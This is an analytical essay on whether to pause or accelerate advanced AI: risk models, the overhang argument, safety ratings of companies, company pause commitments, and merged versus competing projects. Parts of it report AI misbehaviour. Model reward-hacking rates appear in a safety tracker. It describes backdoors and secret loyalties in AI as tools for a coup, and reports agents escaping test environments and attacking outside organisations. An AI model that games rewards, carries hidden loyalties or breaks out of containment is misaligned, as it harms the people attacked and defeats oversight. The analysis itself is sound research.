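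The result changes again when the danger comes from making each advance, as it might in a virology experiment or the first launch of a superintelligent system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time needed for a given set of advances but multiplies the hazard at each moment by 2^ζ, so the total risk from those advances changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, since a hundred risky experiments are equally dangerous over ten years or twenty. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk. That might happen if people ran so many experiments at once that they couldn't learn from one accident before causing the next. Better policy could still offset some of the increase.

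In the timing model, r is zero when speed makes no difference to the risk. Waiting lowers P only if something useful keeps improving in the meantime. Some safety work, such as drafting laws, training inspectors or developing theory, can progress even if AI doesn't. Other work depends on advances in AI, because researchers can't test an idea until a strong enough system exists, so a year in which AI stood still would add little to it. The more safety work depends on advances in AI, the smaller r is before the system exists, and the more valuable a pause is afterwards.

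Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes a passage in which this rate stays above zero as long as the current state of technology carries any risk, even when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. If the safest speed is above zero, stopping for ever is a mistake, but AI could still be moving faster than that speed today, so 2PM's reading that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely doesn't follow.

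### The overhang argument

Some opponents of a pause think it would make AI more dangerous later. Suppose governments ban large training runs for three years while chipmakers and researchers carry on as before. When the ban ends, companies can use three years of new chips and methods all at once, and AI may improve much more abruptly than it would have without the ban. Bostrom adds that people would miss the chance to get used to weaker systems and learn from them. In the extreme case, the ban lasts until anyone can run a dangerous system on a home computer, and no government can control it.

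In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) worries mainly about who could use the spare hardware. When computing power is cheap, more groups can afford to build superintelligence, including small ones with no money for a safety team. Small groups are also harder for inspectors to find and harder to bring into an agreement. McAleese suggests that large companies might reduce the danger by spending heavily on hardware, so that one of them builds superintelligence first. He admits that this could also speed up AI and increase the overall risk.

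There are several replies. A pause that also slowed chip production would leave a smaller overhang, and governments could raise the limit on training runs in steps instead of removing it all at once. Chipmakers also build factories in response to demand, so a company that uses up today's spare chips gives them a reason to make more. Accelerating now might therefore bring the whole process forward without leaving any less hardware for later. These replies are weaker for an overhang in methods, since new ideas are much harder to monitor or ration than factories.

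The timing model gives the size of the overhang effect at which a pause would do more harm than good. With the earlier inputs of 20 per cent for P and 0.2 per cent for h, a pause that delays arrival by three years lowers P to 14.8 per cent if r is 10 per cent. The abrupt restart would then have to raise P by about a third to cancel the benefit of the pause. If r is 1 per cent, raising P by less than 1 per cent of its value would be enough. The overhang argument is therefore strong only if safety progress is slow.

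Overhang is one of more than a dozen ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help most. If a pause exempts national security, the work may move into secret military programmes. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to slow down and use up its own lead on safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, but he puts current leads at only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but it might become permanent or push development abroad. A strictly enforced international ban would be even more likely to become permanent.

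### What is known about r, h and P

Nobody has measured r. That would require knowing how likely the same advanced AI would be to cause a catastrophe with this year's safety methods and with next year's, and researchers know neither probability. They can count the faults in existing systems, but a drop in that number might not mean that a far more capable system would be safer too.

McAleese's estimate is an example of how people arrive at a figure without any measurement. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a compromise between the 90 per cent or more he would expect with no safety work and Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for the century, which assumes a great deal of safety work. He then guessed that each year of research would remove about one percentage point, which at a risk of 50 per cent means an r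 of 2 per cent. He expected the research to speed up as more people joined and as their experiments came to use the methods of the final system, and to slow down as the easy problems ran out. He could not say how these effects would combine, so he assumed that the risk would fall by the same amount each year.

His figures also depend heavily on when AGI arrives. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2041, when McAleese's line gives a risk of 31 per cent. By February 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the forecast had moved to mid-2030, when the line gives about 42 per cent. Bostrom doesn't estimate r either. His tables range from no progress to a 99 per cent fall in risk each year.

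r could be negative for a time. If cheaper hardware lets careless groups enter the field, or if future systems are harder to inspect than today's, each year of waiting makes the arrival of advanced AI more dangerous.

Even if r is probably zero, the chance that it is higher adds to the expected loss from acceleration. Suppose r has a one in ten chance of being 10 per cent and is otherwise zero. Its average is 1 per cent, which was just enough in the earlier example for acceleration to raise existential risk. This assumes that P is the same in both cases. If safety research works quickly only when AI is not very dangerous to begin with, the expected loss is smaller.

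The evidence on h is better for natural dangers than for human ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. For human causes, McAleese relies on Ord's judgements in *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. McAleese adds these to the risks from other environmental damage and natural causes and gets a total of about 0.003 per cent a year. If these were the only other threats to humanity, a year of safety research that removed one percentage point of risk would offset the risk added by more than 300 years of waiting.

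Future technologies change that picture. Ord put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 for the century, unforeseen risks at 1 in 30 and other human-made risks at 1 in 50. Together these make about 8 per cent, or a little under 0.1 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. It may well be uneven, because much of the danger would arrive with particular inventions. This is the best argument for getting advanced AI first. If AI arrives before the other dangerous technologies and goes well, it could help humanity handle them. If it arrives last, humanity has to survive each of them without its help and then face the risk from AI as well. McAleese replies that getting AI first also leaves less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit. He would prefer to slow down the other dangerous technologies too.

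Bostrom thinks h may also rise shortly before AGI, since specialised AI systems could help people make bioweapons or raise the chance of a major war. A higher h would limit how long a late pause should last. With P at 10 per cent and h at 1 per cent a year, a pause is worth continuing only while r is above 9 per cent. In his scenario, this justifies pausing through the burst and the year after it, but not through the five slower years that follow.

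Estimates of P range from a few per cent to near certainty. McAleese reports a 2014 expert survey with an average answer of 18 per cent and a later one with a median of 5 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. These figures aren't directly comparable. A few very high answers can pull an average far above the median, and Ord's estimate of 10 per cent covers the whole century, so it includes the chance that advanced AI doesn't arrive. Most importantly for the timing model, an estimate that assumes decades of successful safety work can't be used as the risk of launching next year.

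The table shows how much one year of acceleration changes existential risk, in percentage points, when h is 0.1 per cent, roughly Ord's figure. A minus sign means acceleration lowers the risk.

| Rate of safety progress r | P = 5% | P = 20% | P = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 1% a year | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.45 |
| 10% a year | +0.41 | +1.92 | +4.95 |

Someone who puts P at 5 per cent should welcome acceleration unless r is above about 1.9 per cent. At a P of 50 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. Unless r is negative, a year's acceleration in this model can lower existential risk by at most h, about a tenth of a percentage point here, but it could raise the risk by several points. Anyone who claims that a year of acceleration is harmless has to argue that r is close to zero or that h is much higher than Ord thought.

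## How much the risk differs between companies

Whether backing a careful company makes up for the risk added by advanced AI arriving earlier depends largely on the developer gap D. Nobody has measured D. Outsiders can only work out what could make transition risk differ between companies and look for signs of such differences in what companies publish and do.

### Where a difference could come from

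Suppose a company has just finished an advanced AI system. Let f be the chance that the system has a fault that would cause an existential catastrophe, c the chance that the company's tests catch the fault, and s the chance that the company then holds the system back until it has repaired it. The risk from that company is

P = f × (1 − c × s).

In an invented example, f is 20 per cent at two companies. The careful company has a 50 per cent chance of catching the fault and an 80 per cent chance of stopping if it catches it, so its P is 0.20 × (1 − 0.40), or 12 per cent. The careless company has a 40 per cent chance of catching the fault and a 25 per cent chance of stopping if it catches it, so its P is 0.20 × (1 − 0.10), or 18 per cent. D, the difference between the two, is six percentage points.

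Nearly all of that gap comes from the careful company's greater willingness to stop. If it became as reluctant to stop as its rival, its risk would rise to 17.5 per cent and D would shrink to half a percentage point.

Spending on safety can lower f through research into better training methods and raise c through better tests. Honesty about results also raises c, because a test helps only if the people who run it report bad news to someone who can act on it.

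Security against theft matters because a thief may be less careful than the company. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that someone steals the careful company's system and launches it first, and that this launch would carry the same 18 per cent risk as the careless company's. The careful company's risk then rises to 13.8 per cent, and D falls from 6 points to 4.2.

D also depends on what a company does with its lead. Someone at a careful company might put the risk at 15 per cent if their employer builds advanced AI and 30 per cent if a rival does. That suggests a D of 15 points, but the rival may still launch its own system a year later. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of surviving both launches is 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5 per cent, whichever comes first, and D is zero. For the order to matter, the leading company has to change what happens next. It could use its system to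 find faults in later ones, or show governments which rules are workable while they are still deciding.

### What the safety ratings compare

The fullest public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, press reports and a 35-question survey. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew best against written standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0. The table leaves out two of the six areas, current harms and information sharing, though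 both count towards the overall grade.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- | F |
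| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The existential-safety column is the closest to P. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of AI systems used inside the company, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. The highest grade is C- in the institute's text but D+ in its table. Either way, Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade, and Google DeepMind is one step lower. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three, but placed them above the rest because they had done more research and helped more outside researchers. The gap in this column therefore comes from research done so far, and is little evidence of who has a workable plan.

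The overall grades differ slightly more among the leading companies, but they also count privacy, watermarking and military contracts, which are only loosely related to the chance of catastrophe. Two of the indicators are whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could do badly on both and still test its systems well.

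Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 0.38 points, about the difference between a C and a C+. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on that order or whether it resulted from one or two reviewers' grades.

The lowest grades may reflect a lack of disclosure as much as carelessness. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four companies that did not answer the survey, and all four are among the bottom five. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take official company reports as truthful. Secrecy removes one check on a company, but it does not in itself make its systems faulty.

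The order also changes quickly. Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, under a headline that the top performers were widening their lead. Half a year later, OpenAI had slipped from C+ to C, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. A ranking that changes this much in six months is a weak guide to how careful a company will be when advanced AI arrives, perhaps several years from now, which is what matters to someone choosing an employer or an investment today.

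Other ratings add less evidence than they would if they were fully independent. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' published safety frameworks, supplied the index's indicators for that area and much of the underlying evidence, although the institute's reviewers did their own scoring. Any agreement between the two ratings is therefore partly due to their shared material.

### Money, security and honesty

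The survey included a question about how many technical staff at each company work mainly on safety research. Z.ai said it had more than ten, who work on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI and Anthropic each described several teams but gave no numbers. OpenAI also mentioned that its foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and protecting society from the effects of AI, but this figure does not show how much OpenAI spends on making its own systems safe. Outsiders can count published papers, but they cannot tell from them how much computing power a safety team gets or whether anyone acts on its findings.

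Security is even harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute could not assess what companies spend to protect their model weights, the stored numbers a thief would need to run a model, because companies rarely disclose it. Outsiders mostly hear about failures. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested. If the allegation is true, the case shows that a spy got in and that OpenAI noticed. A company that has never reported a spy may have better security or may have failed to catch one.

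Theft of model weights may be a problem for every leading American company. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing them from American companies, and he does not single out any company as safe. If he is right, one company's greater caution reduces the risk less than it seems to, because a government that has the company's weights can use them without the same caution.

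Honesty about results is easier to see, but honest companies give their critics more to criticise. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its staff were already using the model before outside testers finished their work. The reviewers rightly criticised this, since a dangerous system can do harm inside a company before any release. Most of the other companies disclosed nothing about this, so it is unclear whether they do better. Similarly, outsiders know only from Google DeepMind's own answer that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and left them out of the summary it published.

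Outsiders can see some gaps in honesty without a company's help. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a policy for whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing. Meta has a reasonable written policy, but the reviewers marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. They also found almost no truly independent review of safety tests at any of the companies. Even Anthropic, which has the highest grade for governance, had no independent audit, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers. Outsiders therefore rely on what each company tells them about the most dangerous results.

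### Promises to stop

In the invented example, D depended mostly on s, the chance that a company holds back a system after finding a serious fault. Until 2026, the best public evidence about s was the companies' own promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, describes the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing on its own if it could not meet its standards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now promises to consider a pause, and its decision depends partly on what competitors are doing.

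How much this changed D depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its promise. If it would have, s has fallen, perhaps a long way. If it would have found a reason to carry on, s was always low and the new policy only makes this plain. Either way, outsiders have lost something, because it is harder to hold the company to a promise to think about pausing than to a clear promise.

There is a serious defence of the change: a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, so anyone who thinks D is large has a reason to make pausing conditional on the competition. But this condition is most likely to prevent a pause in a close race, when every company is most tempted to launch. A company that will stop only when it is comfortably ahead may therefore never stop.

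The new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from it. The reports compare the risk from Anthropic's systems with the risk from other developers' systems, and this comparison can strongly influence the decision to go ahead. Every company can reason this way, and if each of ten developers finds that it adds little to the danger the other nine already pose, all ten will go ahead.

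Other companies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and its leaders can override their internal safety advisory group. Google DeepMind has in effect abandoned the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and the reviewers could not tell who, apart from its executives, could halt a launch. Meta has also weakened its commitments, and its framework gives the board no power over launches. Russell said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes somewhat further than the documents, which mostly just allow companies to go ahead. Still, none of these documents would prevent a determined chief executive from launching.

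A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its commitment to limits than its promises are. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. That suggests it will sometimes accept a real loss to keep a limit. Yet when an interviewer asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible part in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the system had been used. A company can't enforce its limits on a customer if it can't see what that customer does with its system.

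Actual pauses and delays are also better evidence than promises, but they can be hard to interpret. A company can delay a release while its staff keep using the model, or stop one kind of training while the rest continues. It may also pause because something has just gone wrong, in which case the pause suggests a higher s, but the accident suggests that f is higher or c lower than people thought. A company that has never paused might be reckless, or it might have had less reason to pause.

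Anthropic judged its Mythos system, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in most major software, too dangerous for an unrestricted release. In June 2026 it released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, and OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. Anthropic had shown some willingness to hold back, but the government set a stricter limit. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that by November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released new versions of Sol and of its flagship model, Astra.

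Late in 2026, OpenAI began to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, which could make s easier to judge. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #197*, cautiously called this at least some form of embedded evaluation. Evaluators inside a company could see whether a bad test result delays a launch, which no published policy can show. How much the public learns will depend on what the evaluators are free to publish. Zvi also reported that Amodei had set out what AI legislation should include and described steps that Anthropic was already taking on its own.

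### How the systems behave

Another approach is to test the companies' products rather than compare their policies. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker with 17 tests of how models behave as agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did it 4.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

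These differences are much larger than those between the leaders' grades, but they don't produce one consistent order of companies. Google DeepMind had the two best models on another test, which measures resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Gemini 4 Argon gave way within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for the worst model, one of Nvidia's. Google DeepMind therefore came near the bottom on one test and top on the other, though with different models, so the two results suggest opposite conclusions about how careful the company is.

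The tests measure something real, because a company has to work to stop its models cheating. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. That makes them more trustworthy than a company's own figures, although Gray Swan developed 12 related benchmarks with Nvidia. But a company whose model rarely cheats on today's tasks might still launch a dangerous successor, so the results are evidence about f for current products and hardly any evidence about s.

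Accidents outside the laboratory are even harder to compare. When an AI agent gets into an outside system without permission, the public finds out only if someone notices and discloses it. Suppose one company has 10 such incidents in a year and detects 80 per cent of them, while another has 20 and detects 10 per cent. If both disclose everything they detect, the first reports eight incidents and the second reports two, so the company with twice as many incidents looks four times as safe. Detection does vary between companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses a powerful model to read the full record of its internal coding agents' work, including their reasoning, and to raise an alarm when the agents seem to depart from what the user intended. A company without such a system would miss more incidents and so have fewer to disclose.

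How a company responds to incidents reveals more about it than how many it has had. The institute's reviewers faulted Alibaba Cloud for an incident in which its agents acted without permission, but credited the company with handling it properly. Quick disclosure and a lasting fix are signs of a higher c and s. Even so, a company can handle a small accident well and behave differently when stopping would mean losing the race.

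### Is the gap large?

Karnofsky argues for a sizeable D, starting from the idea that alignment, making AI systems do what their designers intend, comes in degrees. He thinks several fairly basic measures could improve the odds that early systems of roughly human ability are aligned well enough, even if researchers make no surprising discoveries. A company that pays more attention to such measures and invests more in them would then run a lower risk than one that doesn't, so it could matter which company builds these systems first. In the formula, f and c can differ between companies even though nobody knows how to bring f to zero.

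The ratings give this view some support, since several companies seem to skip things that others do routinely. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at four of the nine companies, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If basic measures work, omissions like these could add several percentage points to the risk. But basic measures are the easiest to copy, and if rivals adopt them, D shrinks because everyone has become safer. This is one of the effects Karnofsky hopes a careful company will have.

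Yudkowsky and Soares think f is close to one for anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods. On this view, a company that found the fault could not repair it even in a few years. It would have to stop indefinitely, so it would not build superintelligence first. Any company that did would have launched a system it could not make safe, so D is near zero. People who share this view say what matters is whether a company would notice that its efforts were failing and stop, and they don't believe any of the leading companies would.

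The difference in risk between companies, D, would have to be extremely close to zero for the choice of company not to matter. Suppose the risk is 99 per cent with a careless company and 97 per cent with a careful one. Choosing the careful company triples the chance of survival, from 1 to 3 per cent, and at Bostrom's rate those two points are worth more than 20 million years of delay. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger argument based on their proposed alternative, a global ban. If a ban is achievable, and if strengthening any developer makes it less likely, backing the careful company could do harm even with a D of two points.

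The low grades for existential safety fit their view but don't confirm it. The reviewers judged how well companies had prepared, and a poorly prepared company could still be lucky if alignment turns out to be easy. Karnofsky and his opponents disagree mainly about whether success with today's models is evidence about much more capable ones. Optimists point out that current models understand instructions and mostly follow them, and that alignment looks like ordinary engineering, which a company can do more or less of. Pessimists reply that these models still flatter users and can be tricked easily, and that controlling a superintelligence would require far stronger methods. If the pessimists are right, even large differences in effort between companies may barely change P.

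A third argument is that caution helps, but the companies will end up equally cautious. One reason is that a careful company loses investors and staff if it falls behind, so it has to move roughly as fast as its rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models, but reversed course between 2024 and 2026. They also weakened their promises to pause over a similar period. Technical differences fade too. Some people once argued that Google DeepMind was the more dangerous developer because it relied on training by trial and error, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly trained models to predict text. All three now also use trial and error to train their language models.

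Regulation also pushes companies toward similar practices. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and explain major changes. As these and the European Union's deadlines approached, five of the nine companies published or updated fuller frameworks. The institute thought Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. So far, though, these rules have probably done more to standardize companies' documents than their decisions, because a company can publish a framework and still let its executives overrule it.

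Competition and law both shrink D, but competition raises the risk while law lowers it. In the invented example, if competition made the careful company as reluctant to stop as its rival, one company would be at 17.5 per cent and the other at 18. If a law made the careless company test and stop like the careful one, both would be at 12 per cent. A small D can therefore be very good or very bad news, but in either case it makes the choice between companies less important.

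The evidence for a gap in risk is much stronger between the three leaders and the companies with the lowest grades than it is among the leaders. The gain from supporting the careful company depends on which company would otherwise have arrived first. Suppose D is one point against another leading company and six points against a company that does hardly any safety work. If the careful company would displace another leader four times out of five, the average gain from its arriving first is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6, or two points. The companies with the worst grades may also be less likely to win. DeepSeek, for example, did not have a model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026. Helping Anthropic get ahead mostly means displacing OpenAI or Google DeepMind, where the evidence for any gap is weakest.

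## How ownership and outside oversight change the risk

If the leading companies are about equally careful, who owns them and who can overrule them may matter more. Ownership and control can also change after someone has backed a company, as they have at OpenAI. New owners can abandon the company's safety practices. A government with the power to halt a launch can make up for poor practices within a company.

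### One project or several

Advanced AI could come from competing private companies, as it would today, or from a single national project formed by merging the companies or closing all but the leader. A government could run such a project itself, or several governments could hand the work to an international body.

| Arrangement | Safety effort | Security against theft | Ability to stop | Chance that a small group takes lasting power |
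|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Rivalry cuts it, though companies may also compete to look safe | Thieves can pick the weakest company | Each company fears losing its place | Lower, because rivals can expose one another |
| Merged national project | No domestic race | One target, better defended but more tempting | Easier at home, harder if the aim is to beat China | High |
| Government-run project | No need for profit, but military pressure | Direct help from the security services | Officials can order it, but nobody independent can | Highest, if the same people control the AI and the army |
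| International body | No race between members | Staff from many countries have access | Can stop for everyone, if members agree | Depends on who controls the body |

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought compare having several American AGI projects with having one. Their best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain.

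Merging AI companies into one project would leave it without domestic rivals, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit may be modest because teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. A commenter on their post had not seen competition improve safety in this way and expected companies to guard valuable safety methods rather than share them. The companies' retreat from their promises to pause supports the commenter's view.

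Merging American AI projects could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling their computing power might lengthen it, and the United States could use the extra time to pause when a pause would help most. But China might merge its own projects in response, and the American project might slow down because of bureaucracy, a shortage of new ideas, or Chinese attempts to hold it back, such as a blockade of Taiwan. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it hard to defend a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

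It is just as uncertain whether a single project or several companies would be more secure. Suppose thieves have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model weights from a single project, and a 30 per cent chance of stealing them from each of three smaller companies. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, so the single project is safer. If government help cut the chance to 15 per cent for each company, the chance of at least one theft would be about 39 per cent, and the three companies would be safer. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the government could provide or require such security, though they say they are not experts on security.

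The commenter on their post applies similar reasoning to accidents. Each project is like a draw from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AI systems, and a single dangerous one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of five projects has an independent 5 per cent chance of drawing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent. A safe system that arrives three months before a dangerous one may not help much if destroying humanity is easier than defending it.

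Davidson replied that one good project might instead make the others safer. It could share a working alignment method, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or show that a careful company can compete. He expected this effect to dominate for the next few years, but thought it could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. The 23 per cent figure is also too high if the projects use similar methods, since they would then tend to succeed or fail together. A single project also draws from the urn again each time it builds a new system.

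A government-run project would lack a check that exists now. Anthropic could refuse to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model only because the government did not own the company.

An international body could build advanced AI on behalf of its members or only prevent others from building it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) favour prevention. A joint project would remove the race between its members, but Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, and sharing ownership would not change that.

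### How AI could replace people's cooperation

A coup needs soldiers who will obey, and afterwards a dictator needs officials, police and engineers to keep the country running. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. Advanced AI could do much of their work. If AI systems fly the drones, watch the population and run the offices, the people who control those systems need hardly anyone else's cooperation.

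Davidson and Hadshar describe two advantages that a single project would give plotters. First, with no rival selling something similar, a small group could keep the most advanced systems for itself. Second, the group could more easily hide *secret loyalties*, undetected biases in an AI system towards the interests of its developers or a small group. Such a system might slant its advice slightly, or contain a back door that the group could use later. If the government and the army adopted the system, the group would have influence over both. Rival companies have experts who might discover these loyalties, although fierce competition can also give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks.

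Unless developers also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, progress on alignment could make a coup easier, because plotters need an AI that reliably does what its developers intend. An AI takeover could still follow a human one. Plotters who replaced the people around them with AI would have to trust it completely, and few people would be left to notice if it began to pursue its own aims.

Whether such a group could keep power is less clear. Other countries have their own armies, factories and AI systems, and a dictator who depends on imported chips is vulnerable. Davidson and Hadshar argue that the danger of permanent dictatorship depends on explosive growth, which could put a group that had seized the American government so far ahead that nobody could remove it. With slower growth, rivals would have more time to catch up.

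### A wider developer gap

The definition of P already includes permanent tyranny, but the formula for comparing companies counted only faults in the AI. A company can avoid every accident and still produce a permanently bad outcome by giving a few people control, so the developer gap D has to include both risks.

Let a be the chance that people lose control of the system, and m the chance, if they do not, that someone uses it to seize power for good. Then

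P = a + (1 − a) × m.

In the earlier invented example, the careful company had a 12 per cent chance of an accident and the careless one 18 per cent. Suppose the careful company keeps its best systems to itself and works closely with one government, giving it an m of 8 per cent, while the careless company sells to everyone and has an m of 1 per cent. P is then 19.0 per cent for the careful company and 18.8 per cent for the careless one, so the careful company's six-point advantage disappears.

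The formula also shows why sensible people disagree about merging the companies. Suppose a merger cuts a by one fifth but raises m from 2 to 6 per cent. The merger then raises P from 11.8 to 13.5 per cent if a starts at 10 per cent, but lowers P from 51 to 43.6 per cent if a starts at 50 per cent. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many in the field do, and they recognise that a higher figure could reverse their conclusion.

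They also think the number of projects matters much less than how well people design them. A single project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with many companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could each need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, the government could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and key parts of chip production across democratic countries.

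Davidson and Hadshar have not seen a plan that would reliably restrain a single project once it had enormous power. A company with rivals has to sell its products to survive, while a monopoly shares access only because a rule requires it to, and a powerful enough monopoly might get the rule changed.

### Oversight that binds whoever leads

Backing the more careful developer lowers existential risk by D × Δq. If D is two percentage points and the backing raises that developer's chance of arriving first by one point, risk falls by 0.02 points. The effect of a rule that every developer has to obey doesn't depend on Δq. If the rule lowers P by one point for whoever arrives first, existential risk falls by one point, fifty times as much as from backing the careful developer.

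But one person can rarely bring in such a rule. A campaigner who raises the chance of the rule passing by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.01 points, half as much as the person who backed a developer. So oversight isn't necessarily the better cause for an individual. Its advantages are that the campaigner doesn't have to guess which company will win or be the most careful, and doesn't have to speed up any of them.

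Oversight can raise both c, the chance of catching a dangerous fault, and s, the chance of holding the system back afterwards. In the earlier example, if a regulator made the careless company hold back a faulty system as readily as the careful one does, the careless company's risk of an accident would fall from 18 per cent to 13.6 per cent, even if its tests got no better. The gap between the two companies' risks would shrink from 6 percentage points to 1.6.

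A rule may also delay advanced AI. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a six-month delay adds at most 0.05 percentage points of risk, so on the impersonal view even a small fall in P would justify the delay. For people alive now, the same delay is about as bad as a 0.4 percentage point increase in extinction risk.

Overseers can misuse their power too. An official who can suspend any model could protect a favoured company, or demand that an AI system serve the ruling party. Such oversight might lower the chance of an accident while raising m.

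### What is in force

The European Union's AI Act has some of the firmest legal backing of the measures in place in December 2026. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of very capable models must have outside experts test them, monitor them after release and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company that sells $50 billion a year. A fine of that size might not deter a company that thought it was about to win the AI race.

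The Act's first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during tests. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, though officially the Commission had only requested information.

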